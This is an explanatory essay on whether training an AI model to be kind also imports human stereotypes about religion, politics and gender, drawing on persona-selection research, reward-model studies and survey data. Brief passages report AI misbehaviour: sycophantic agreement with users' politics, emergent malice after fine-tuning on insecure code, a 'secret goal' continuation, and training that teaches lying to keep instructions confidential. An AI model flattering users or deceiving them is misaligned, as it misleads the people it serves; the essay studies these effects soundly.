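# Which Human Stereotypes an AI Model Takes On When It Is Trained to Be an Ideal Assistant

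## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what it would mean to import a stereotype

Companies make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a large language model, a program that produces text, to be helpful, kind and honest. In human writing, those traits often appear alongside others, such as a religion, a political leaning, a gender or a social class. A model that learns to be kind may therefore also pick up the religion or politics of the kind people described in its training text, without anyone intending it.

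Companies do not set out to give an assistant a religion, but they do pay people to rate its answers, and those raters reward answers that are nice and helpful. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, a 2023 blog post, suggested as "just a theory" that the model learns to be nice and also learns a similar but distinct behavior, answering every question the way a nice person would. If text links niceness with Buddhists or Christians, the model's answers about religion would then change too.

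### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of books, news articles, code and forum threads, adjusting it until it can predict what comes next from the start of a document. A model with only this training is called a base model. Besides grammar, it needs some way of multiplying to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model continuing a forum argument also needs some representation of the people arguing, including their aims, temperaments and ways of writing. A persona is a character with a recognisable set of traits that the model can write as. For instance, a base model that continues a speech by Barack Obama writes in an Obama persona.

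The components of these characters appear early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers searched successive versions of the open model OLMo-3 for trait directions, meaning directions in a model's internal activity along which the expression of a trait rises or falls. They found working directions after the model had trained on about 0.22% of the text. Adding directions from the base model to the finished assistant's activity still changed its behaviour.

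A base model does not reliably answer questions, because it treats a question as text to continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to a prompt that begins "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B wrote George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a remark about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained as an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

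Developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model without further training. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 in which the prompt held fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful character labelled "Assistant", and the model continued the pattern. Here, "the Assistant" (capitalized) means the persona that answers users, and "assistant training" means everything developers do to shape that persona's behavior after the model has learned to predict text.

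### Example answers, ratings and written principles

Developers usually begin by collecting questions with good replies and training the model on them by the same method as before, predicting the next piece of text. The model learns the question-and-answer format and a default manner. It can also learn the habits of whoever wrote the replies, and Lambert reports that most replies used at this stage are now written by other models. A new assistant could therefore pick up a leaning from an older one, even if no stereotype about kind people is involved.

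Ratings come next. People compare several answers to the same question and rank them. They cannot rank every answer a model will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons, a method that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes under its usual name, direct preference optimization.)

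A short formula shows where a carried-over trait could enter. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal result of training against a reward model as

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{base}(y|x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

where $\pi_{base}(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ before this step, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how much the score counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For two possible answers to the same question, $Z_x$ cancels:

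$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_r(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{base}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{base}(y_2|x)}\,\exp\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

Suppose $y_1$ is a devout answer and $y_2$ a secular one. If both get the same score, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the devout answer scores one unit higher and $\beta$ is 1, its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. This can happen even if the raters never saw a question about religion, because the reward model scores the devout answer by extending what it learned from ratings of other things. Real training only approximates the formula, so the odds can also shift in another way. One network handles all questions, and an adjustment made for one topic can change the answers on another.

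Developers build a reward model from a language model, and that language model partly determines how the reward model generalizes from the ratings it is trained on. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and some from Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and one Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Across 54 such prompts, the Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The underlying language models already differed in the same way.

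The team then trained its own reward models from both families, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and did not close. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two families close together, and even that was not enough in a smaller test with a third family, Qwen. Identical ratings therefore produced different values, and the difference came from text prediction. The models in these experiments were small and the answers were one word long, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown.

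Raters' own preferences also shape the model. Most raters are paid professionals working to instructions, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values. The instructions don't mention some of their preferences. For example, people like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear.

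Companies also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Such a document changes a model only once it is used in training. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce conversations in which the principles matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic has also experimented with training on model-written stories and on documents about who Claude is, as it describes on its research blog.

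Personality training works in much the same way. According to Lambert, Anthropic wanted Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. The model wrote questions related to a trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they showed that trait. Researchers checked the results closely. Still, much of the outcome must depend on what the model already associates with a word such as "open-minded", and it learned those associations from text.

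Some of the written principles are explicitly about politics. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to be able to see Claude as fair, according to a passage of its constitution quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*.

Large developers now add a good deal of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. What Lambert calls the elicitation view holds that assistant training mostly draws out what the model learned from text prediction. Lambert thinks this is likely to be true only of light training. About 5% of the computing used to train DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, came after text prediction, and the scale of such training has since grown. The more of an assistant's behaviour developers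 build at this stage, the less reason there is to expect old associations in text to determine the rest.

### What counts as a carried-over trait

A target trait is one that developers mean to train, like thoughtfulness in Claude 3. A carried-over trait is one that nobody set out to train but that the model picks up because text associates it with a target trait. In a thought experiment from Astral Codex Ten, women are on average nicer and more helpful than men, and raters have rewarded a model for niceness. If someone then asked the model its gender, it would be more likely to answer that it is a woman. Nice people would give that answer more often, even though the answer itself is no nicer than the alternative. The blog's later post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* says that a character's other traits "come along for the ride".

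A stereotype is a belief about what a group of people is like. It may match how the group really differs from other people, exaggerate that difference or contradict it. For one Anthropic study, researchers had a model write 5,000 short biographies of liberals and 5,000 of conservatives. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, almost all the liberals were women, and more than 80% of the conservatives were named John Smith or Tom Smith.

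Trait entanglement means that changing one trait of a model also changes another. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, and its answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved right. Entanglement is broader than carry-over, since two traits can change together merely because they overlap. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that training a model to match people's survey answers on one topic at a time also improved its match on nearly all the other topics. The paper's explanation is that the topics are not independent, since some questions about religion are also about politics or gender.

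Entanglement can depend on which parts of a model are trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how well models learned a persona in one domain with how far it spread to others. When training adjusted the whole network, learning and spread rose together along nearly the same line in every model family, and changing the usual training settings did not separate them. Training only the last three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread.

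### A real difference, a stereotype or a habit of text

A model that links niceness with some group may have learned a fact about that group, as models do learn such facts. In the Anthropic study with the biographies, the model was about 96% confident that a political liberal would agree that climate change is real and a significant problem. People who checked a sample of the model's judgements overwhelmingly confirmed them. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) treats a language model as a map from a person's circumstances to their likely beliefs and choices, and uses it to reconstruct how people vote.

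In the biographies, by contrast, the model has a stereotype. Women may well be more common among liberals than among conservatives, but liberals are not almost all women, and few conservatives are called Tom Smith. An assistant that drew on this stereotype would resemble a caricature of a group rather than its typical member.

Other associations exist only in text and involve no belief about any group. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names and the number of states are connected because both appear in writing from the same century. They also report that when someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by giving its goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely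 implausible that Claude's assistant training would have encouraged it.

A model's political lean could come from the text it learned to imitate. Astral Codex Ten proposes that liberals write most of the highest-quality text online, such as newspaper articles and academic papers, and that models pick up the opinions while imitating the quality. The blog gives no figures for this. If it is right, the lean is unrelated to kindness, and a company could train a rude assistant and find the same politics. Surveys would be of limited help in detecting this, because they can show whether religious people are in fact kinder, or whether the public believes so, but not who wrote the text a model learned from.

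### The question as a causal one

Would a model hold the religious or political trait if its developers had trained only the kindness? To find out, a researcher could take one base model and make two copies. The first copy gets examples of kind answers that never touch on religion. The second gets the same amount of training on neutral material. If $c$ is a model's average score on a set of questions about religion, the effect of training kindness is

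$$c(\text{kind copy}) - c(\text{neutral copy})$$

The neutral copy matters because even neutral training can shift a model. Graham and colleagues used a politically balanced version of their economics training as a control, and it still moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. A difference between the copies would show that kindness training caused the shift, but not whether the shift came from a real difference, a stereotype or a habit of text.

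Finding a lean in a finished assistant does not show what caused it. Training the assistant to be kind may have brought in opinions associated with kind people, but the base model may also have had the lean already, the raters may have favoured it, or the company may have trained the answers on that subject directly. Each of these would leave the assistant with the same opinions.

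## The argument that traits arrive together, and its rivals

For most questions, the kindest reply is also the one a kind person would give. Raters who reward kind replies therefore cannot control whether a model learns to give the kindest reply or to reply as a kind person would.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot trained to pick strawberries. Its trainers work only on sunny days and reward it whenever a strawberry lands in a metal bucket. The robot may have learned to throw red things at shiny things, so in the evening it throws the strawberries at a streetlight. The trainers can add practice in the dark, but they can correct only the mistakes they think to look for, and they may not think to test how the robot reacts to a passer-by with a red nose. Similarly, developers who train for kindness get something that accompanied kindness in their examples, and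 they find out what it was when somebody asks a new kind of question.

### From a rewarded answer to a character

A base model learns personas and also which traits occur together, because someone who praises a sermon in one paragraph is more likely to mention church in the next. Assistant training then rewards certain answers, and each reward makes the personas that would have given that answer more likely. Those personas also have other traits, including opinions, habits and backgrounds. When a user later asks about something the training never covered, the model answers as those personas would.

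Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model and state it in terms of probability. A base model has a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses that the Assistant may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a question $x$ with an answer $y$ gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted $y$ and less to those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, so a particular conversation can shift it further.

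On this theory, developers should ask what sort of character would give the response in each training example. For instance, a company that wants its assistant to keep instructions confidential could reward it for replying "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding it would make the assistant more likely to lie about other things.

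Several target traits can together suggest one recognisable type of person. Astral Codex Ten presumes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and suggests that the most natural character with these traits is "kind of a hippie". Hippies also care about animals and like to talk about consciousness, as Claude does. The job of assistant may also carry a stereotype, since people have long pictured a helpful secretary as a woman.

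The traits that arrive together need not be pleasant. Google's Gemini models have sometimes written long passages of self-reproach. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Google trained Gemini to be friendly, defer to users and double-check its work, and that the person who does all this is "a people-pleasing doormat with an anxiety disorder". It warns that everything known about the psychology of language models is highly speculative.

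The less a model is told about a character, the more crudely it plays that character. The AI researcher Guive Assadi, whose collection of Claude's self-reported tastes appears in *LLMs roleplay characters*, gave a model a 300-word description of a character from an unfinished story. The description mentioned that she was half French, and her first reply brought up wine and cheese. When Assadi supplied the full story, the model played her well, even in situations far from the plot. A short list such as "helpful, harmless and honest" leaves almost everything about the Assistant open, so the model has to fill the gaps with general associations. A developer who described the character at length would leave less room for stereotype. Assadi regards Claude as a well-developed character with an identifiable social background.

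Newer models also have a closer pattern to copy in earlier AI assistants. The first chatbots had no examples of such assistants in their training text, while current models train on a great deal of writing about ChatGPT and its successors. Marks and colleagues report that this material appears to influence the personas of today's assistants. An older assistant's leanings can therefore reach a new one through this writing as well as through model-written example replies.

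### The argument as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large a shift the argument predicts. Let $X$ be some opinion and $K$ a kind answer to a certain question. Suppose that 40% of the writers in a model's training text hold $X$, that 30% of them would give the kind answer, and that 20% of everyone else would. Then

$$P(X|K)=\frac{0.4\times 0.3}{0.4\times 0.3+0.6\times 0.2}=\frac{0.12}{0.24}=0.5$$

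One kind answer raises the estimate that its writer holds $X$ from 40% to 50%, although the answer had nothing to do with $X$.

Further answers are easier to add in odds. The opinion starts at odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3, and each kind answer multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. After five independent kind answers the odds are

$$\frac{2}{3}\times 1.5^5\approx 5.06$$

which is a probability of about 84%. Ten answers would give 97%. Developers train on many thousands of examples, so by this arithmetic even a faint association in text would end in near certainty.

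The arithmetic goes wrong because real examples are not independent. Among people who hold $X$, someone who has just given a kind answer is more likely than the others to give another. A few kind answers are therefore enough to show what sort of person is writing, and the fiftieth adds almost no information.

Suppose that kind people give kind answers 90% of the time and other people 10% of the time. To match the 30% and 20% above, kind people must make up 25% of those who hold $X$ and 12.5% of the rest. One kind answer still gives 50%. Five now give about 57%, and five thousand give the same, because the estimate cannot rise above the share of kind people who hold $X$:

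$$P(X|\text{kind person})=\frac{0.4\times 0.25}{0.4\times 0.25+0.6\times 0.125}\approx 0.57$$

Training examples also share a source. Thousands of answers may follow the same guidelines, please the same raters or come from the same older model. If their common style is typical of people who hold $X$, the ceiling rises, because the style is evidence for $X$ that doesn't depend on kindness. But every answer gives the same evidence, so additional answers add little.

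A model could still overshoot the ceiling, since nothing forces training to follow Bayes' rule. A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues points out that developers' usual settings give each fine-tuning document more weight than a document had during text prediction. A model can also turn a slight majority into a uniform answer. Astral Codex Ten describes early image generators that drew ten white people when a user asked for a scene with ten people, and suggests they picked the more common option every time. A model that estimated a 57% chance of $X$ and always gave its most likely answer would profess $X$ in every conversation. The thousands of conservatives named Smith in Anthropic's generated biographies look like the same effect.

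The shift can also disappear if the user explicitly asks for a kind reply, because nearly everyone will then give one, whatever they think about $X$. The multiplier falls from 1.5 towards 1, and the estimate stays near 40%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious when the user hadn't asked for insecure code, but not when the user had.

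### How far the theory's authors trust it

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how much of the behaviour it explains. They do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character. They also accept that assistant training teaches some new things, such as Anthropic's format for operating software tools, which no persona in ordinary text knows.

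Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence. In one of their tests, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a probability puzzle, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The missing word was part of the user's message, so a text predictor that had only updated its model of the Assistant should have treated the coin as fair. The base model usually did so across many versions of the test.

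Marks and colleagues find it plausible that the theory may also become less useful as assistant training grows, though they noticed no decline during 2025, when developers greatly expanded that training.

A commenter objected that the theory mostly explains results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, and few are criminals, so the commenter argued that the theory could also have explained the result if models trained on such code had remained harmless. One of the theory's authors replied that the number of criminals does not affect the comparison. Both sides agreed that insecure code is some evidence of malice, so training on it should make a model more malicious than it was before. In the worked example, the 40% determines where the estimate starts, and the ratio of 30% to 20% determines which way it moves.

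That reply addresses the direction of the change but not its size. The commenter also wanted predictions made in advance, which are possible for carried-over traits. A researcher could measure which religion or social class a base model associates with kindness and write down the expected shift before training the assistant.

### Whether harmlessness and honesty are left-wing

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". If so, an assistant's left-wing answers follow from those traits, and no persona is needed to explain them.

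On harmlessness, he argues that developers train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are also central concerns of progressive ethics. He also cites research that left-leaning individuals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that left-leaning governments tend to spend less on the military and to reduce inequality. On honesty, he argues that an honest model affirms the expert consensus that the climate is changing and that vaccines work, and that people who deny these things are more often on the far right.

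Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat models' left-wing lean as a defect are in effect arguing against making models harmless and honest. He sees companies yielding to this criticism. Meta has announced that it wants to remove bias from its Llama models, and xAI has presented its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative.

One contested premise concerns where the lean comes from. Hagendorff holds that base models do not necessarily have it and that it appears to enter during later training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model OLMo 3 on 239 statements from European voting-advice tools at successive stages of its training, and found that the base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant. Base models follow instructions badly and answer inconsistently, so this result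 is better evidence of the lean's direction than of its strength.

Hagendorff cites an experiment that supports the premise about honesty. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. The statements covered everyday facts, science and entries from Wikipedia, and the researchers removed the few political items they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

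The results by topic fit his explanation less well. If the lean came from respect for expert consensus, it should be strongest on a subject such as climate change, but it was far stronger on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements. The persona argument offers another explanation. Accuracy may be associated with left-leaning writers in text, so training a model to be accurate may also give it their other opinions, including sympathy for unions. Fulay and colleagues tested whether simple word patterns in the training data could produce the lean. They found this likely for only one of their four datasets and did not settle on a cause.

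The premise about harmlessness depends on what counts as harm. Research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which Hagendorff discusses, finds that conservatives give moral weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity as well as to harm and fairness. A conservative could argue that betraying a community, undermining parents and teachers, or mocking what people hold sacred is harmful. An assistant built on that view would still refuse to help build a bomb or insult a minority, but it might answer questions about patriotism or blasphemy as a conservative would.

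Hagendorff acknowledges that developers leave these values out, noting that leading companies do not instruct their models to honour authority or tradition. This weakens his conclusion that the lean is inevitable. If the lean depends on which harms developers chose to list, a different list would have produced a different lean.

An assistant can also refuse to insult anyone without taking a position on public policies such as the minimum wage. To connect good manners to policy, Hagendorff relies on studies that associate left-leaning governments with better health and lower inequality. Those studies report correlations, some from the United States alone, and conservatives dispute both the causes and the choice of what to measure.

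An assistant trained to be harmless and honest can decline to take sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences, most of them political, to Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It continued a sentence on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege" and predicted that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would be a disaster. The trained model gave balanced descriptions. Tam suggests that earlier studies found a left lean partly because their tests forced models to agree or disagree. The experiment covers only one small model from 2024, but even one balanced assistant is evidence against the claim that training an assistant to be harmless and honest must give it a left lean, at least if the lean has to show in ordinary answers.

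*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the language of the question also matters, with models giving their most left-libertarian answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. This counts against Hagendorff, because what is harmful or true does not depend on the language of the question. It does not decide between his rivals, because the text a model learned from differs greatly between languages, and kind people may also have different politics in Turkish text than in English text.

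Even if Hagendorff's argument were sound, it would cover only opinions that bear on harm or truth. Claude names favourite films, cities and beers when users ask, and harmlessness gives it no reason to prefer one beer to another. Harmlessness also doesn't explain why the models that Astral Codex Ten discussed moved towards Eastern religions and virtue ethics. Hagendorff could be right about an assistant's answers on climate change even if its religion and tastes come from a persona.

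### Raters, text, company policy and flattery

Raters may reward political views they share. Fulay and colleagues also examined three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher. But Christian and colleagues showed that reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built on, so these scores are weaker evidence about the raters than they appear. A proper test would keep the language model and the instructions fixed and change only the raters. The explanation is less promising for religion because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the raters probably didn't reward Buddhism and may not have seen any question about virtue ethics.

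Of the rival explanations, the politics of the training text has the most data behind it. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the text used to train three families of open models, and had two other language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, by ratios from 1.66 to 2.55. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text closely matched those of the models trained on it, with an average correlation of 0.88. The study did not test whether changing the text would change the models.

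These figures do not support the blog's more specific suggestion that models pick up liberal opinions by imitating high-quality writing. If liberals wrote most of the best text, filtering for quality should raise the left-leaning share. But the ratio was 1.77 in the broad web collection used for most of OLMo 3's training, and 1.66 in the filtered, higher-quality collection used for the last tenth of the computing. General filters may select something other than the newspapers and academic papers the blog had in mind.

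The same study raises a difficulty for the persona argument. In the example answers used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. In the comparisons used at the next stage, the ratio was about 4.5 to one. Fewer than 3% of these documents were political, but the sample of example answers contained 3,289 that leaned left. Training on these could have directly strengthened the model's left lean. To show that training OLMo 3 to be kind shaped any of its politics, a researcher would first have to remove the left-leaning documents from the training data.

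Companies sometimes bias their models on purpose. When early image generators drew almost only white people, their makers pushed them towards diversity, and Astral Codex Ten recalls that Google's Gemini later drew black Vikings and black Nazis. If deliberate policy were the whole explanation, companies with different aims should produce models with different biases. But the blog observed in 2025 that most AI models had a liberal bias, including Grok, which it described as the product of a conservative company. Policy therefore does not fully explain the bias, at least in Grok's case.

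In the Anthropic study that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, training on ratings made models endorse both liberal and conservative statements more often, with a larger increase for the liberal ones. A single persona does not account for this result, but sycophancy might. When the researchers had models answer users who introduced themselves as liberals or conservatives, the larger models tended to agree with whoever was asking. This tendency grew mainly with model size, and training on ratings made little difference to it. Sycophancy explains opinions that change with the user, but it can explain a steady lean only if the model treats an anonymous user as probably liberal.

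Several of these causes may act on the same assistant, but each leads to a prediction that the others do not share.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Traits arrive together | Training on kind answers with no political or religious content also changes religion, class markers and tastes, towards those of the people whom text presents as kind |
| Harmlessness and honesty favour the left | The lean appears only where harm or fact is at stake, and is the same in every language |
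| Raters' own views | Raters with different politics produce a different lean from the same model and instructions |
| Politics of the training text | A rude assistant made from the same base model leans just as far |
| Political examples in assistant training | The lean that assistant training adds disappears when developers delete those examples |
| Company policy | The lean covers the subjects in the company's rules and changes when the company rewrites them |
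| Sycophancy | The assistant's opinion reverses when the user professes the opposite one |

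## What surveys of people say about kindness, politics, religion and gender

If training a model to be kind also changes its politics or religion, its views should shift towards those of the groups that writers associate with kindness. Psychologists have measured both which groups are kinder and which groups people believe are kinder. People are often right about which group is kinder, but they tend to overestimate the difference.

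Psychologists usually report the link between two traits as a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link. A share of people is easier to picture. If both traits follow bell curves and vary together in the standard way, someone in the upper half of the population on one trait is also in the upper half on the other with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

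A correlation of 0.15 gives about 55%, and one of 0.37 gives about 62%.

### Compassionate liberals and polite conservatives

Personality researchers commonly describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five. One of them, agreeableness, covers most of what people mean by being nice, but it predicts people's politics poorly. *Tell Me Who You Vote for*, a paper that reviews studies from several countries, concludes that agreeableness, if it predicts anything, mainly predicts support for social justice and redistribution.

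In 2010 the psychologist Jacob Hirsh and colleagues offered an explanation by splitting agreeableness into compassion, which is concern for other people's feelings, and politeness, which is restraint and respect toward them. Compassion was associated with liberal views, while politeness was associated with conservative ones. Compassionate people also tend to be polite, so the two associations partly cancel when a questionnaire measures only agreeableness as a whole.

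The same split appeared in four later studies of people living in the United States, which ranged from 1,123 to 116,406 participants. More liberal people tended to score higher on compassion and lower on politeness on both of the personality questionnaires the studies used.

Training a model to be kind to people in distress should therefore move it to the political left, while training it to be polite and never pushy should move it to the right. Developers do both, so we can't predict the overall shift from the human data.

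Part of the link between politeness and conservatism may arise because the usual questionnaire includes a question about respect for authority, which is itself close to a conservative value. *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions* (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that personality questionnaires sometimes include questions that also measure political attitudes. A model could learn to say please and thank you without learning to defer to institutions, and in that case there is less reason to expect a shift to the right.

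The link between compassion and liberalism is real but small. Arceneaux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, on conservatism and five kinds of moral concern. Conservatism had a correlation of −0.146 with concern about care and −0.215 with fairness. By the formula above, someone in the upper half for care has about a 55% chance of being in the more liberal half of the population. Conservatism correlated more strongly, and positively, with concern about loyalty (0.288), authority (0.367) and sanctity (0.372). Going by the human data, training a model to respect authority would shift it further to the right than training it to care would shift it to the left.

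Openness to experience, the Big Five trait that includes curiosity, is also associated with politics. Another meta-analysis cited by Arceneaux and colleagues, covering more than 575,000 observations, gives a correlation of −0.145 between openness and conservatism. Anthropic wanted Claude 3 to be curious and open-minded, and these traits predict about as much of a liberal lean as compassion does. To test the effect of kindness alone, a researcher has to keep curiosity out of the training examples.

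Arceneaux and colleagues think the evidence for deep psychological differences between liberals and conservatives is weak. Most studies compare how people describe themselves with their stated politics at one point in time, so they cannot show that a personality trait causes a political view. That objection matters less for a language model, which can learn the association whatever its cause.

### Kind to whom

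The political difference depends on who receives the kindness. In a survey of about 3,360 people, *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* reports that conservatism correlated at −0.20 with love for all other people, −0.065 with love for friends and 0.065 with love for family. The last two correlations are tiny, but they show that conservatives do not report less love for every group.

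Results from a Dutch survey are similar to those from the United States. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, people on the left put more weight on benevolence, or care for those close to them (a correlation of 0.14 with left-wing answers), and on universalism, or concern for people in general (0.22). People on the right put more weight on conformity (0.17).

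An assistant has no family and mostly deals with strangers, so the examples used to train its kindness are closer to kindness toward people in general, which liberals report more often. If developers used stories about looking after an elderly parent instead, the model would probably shift less to the left, or not at all, judging by the survey data.

The link also weakens when researchers ask about particular politicians. *Aspect-Level Personality Characteristics of U.S. Presidential Candidate Supporters* describes two studies with 1,257 participants in all. People who preferred Hillary Clinton scored higher on openness and lower on politeness, among other differences, and people who preferred Bernie Sanders scored higher on openness and lower on volatility. Compassion did not predict support for either candidate. Donald Trump's supporters may be an exception. *Trump supporters report higher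 levels of psychopathy, manipulativeness, callousness, and narcissism* (Dolan, 2025) describes two large surveys in which people with favourable views of Trump scored lower on empathy and compassion.

The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that liberals and conservatives do not differ in empathy, but Morris's *Empathy and the Liberal-Conservative Political Divide in the U.S* presents evidence that they do.

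### How people exaggerate the political difference

In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt compared what liberals and conservatives value with what people think each group values. They gave a moral questionnaire to 2,212 American visitors to a research website. Participants answered some parts as themselves and other parts as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would.

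In one part, participants rated how much harm, such as someone's suffering, matters in deciding whether an act is wrong. On a six-point scale, conservatives averaged 3.43 and liberals 4.00, a gap of 0.57. When participants answered as they thought a typical conservative and a typical liberal would, the averages were 2.46 and 3.77, a gap of 1.31. They correctly expected liberals to give higher ratings, but they made the gap more than twice as large as it was, mostly by underestimating conservatives' ratings.

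The pattern held for the other moral concerns. Across ten measures, the imagined typical liberal and typical conservative differed by an average of 1.41, while real liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal differed from those who called themselves strongly conservative by only 0.98. Participants also exaggerated how much more conservatives care about authority and tradition, which should strengthen the prediction that a deferential model will lean right.

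Liberals exaggerated the most. On the harm question, they imagined a gap of 1.78, moderates 0.97, and conservatives 0.58, which was almost exactly the true figure. If Astral Codex Ten is right that liberals write most of the best text online, a model trained on that text could learn an especially exaggerated picture of how callous conservatives are. But the sample was not representative, and more than half the participants were liberals. Some may also have taken "typical" to mean someone who agrees with every party position.

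Scheffer, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Stereotypes About Compassion Across the Political Spectrum*, also found that participants in five studies rated the average Democrat as more compassionate than the average Republican. When participants rated their own compassion on a single question, the two parties did not consistently differ. Ellwood (2021), in *Study uncovers a political stereotype that Democrats are more compassionate than Republicans*, reports that the first three studies used online samples from 2015, and the other two surveyed voters in Iowa and Pennsylvania during the 2016 elections. Among these more politically active voters, Republicans exaggerated in favour of their own party.

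The two teams may disagree about the real difference because they asked different questions. Scheffer and colleagues asked how compassionate people are, and Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked how much harm counts in moral judgement. A person can feel great compassion and still think it a poor guide to policy. An article in The Conversation describes Republican and Democratic voters as similarly compassionate, with Trump supporters as the exception, but adds that Democrats treat compassion as a political value. Writing about compassion in politics would then sound Democratic, but writing about compassion at a hospital bedside would not clearly suggest either party.

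### Suspicion of atheists

Many people, including some atheists, associate immorality with atheism. *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists* (Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2017) measured this in 13 countries without asking participants for their opinion of atheists.

The study's 3,256 participants read about a man who tortured animals as a child and later murdered five homeless people, then chose which of two descriptions of him was more probable. About half chose between "a teacher" and "a teacher who does not believe in any god". For the others, the second description was a teacher who is a religious believer. The plain "teacher" is always at least as probable, because it includes teachers of every belief. People mistakenly choose the longer description when it seems to fit the story, so comparing how often each group did this shows whether people more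 easily imagine the killer as an atheist or a believer.

Using a statistical model, the team estimated an error rate of 58% for the atheist and 30% for the believer. Among participants who did not believe in God, the rates were 52% and 28%. The gap varied between countries. The published coefficients imply rates of about 64% and 25% in the United States, but 29% and 27% in Finland, where the researchers found no clear prejudice.

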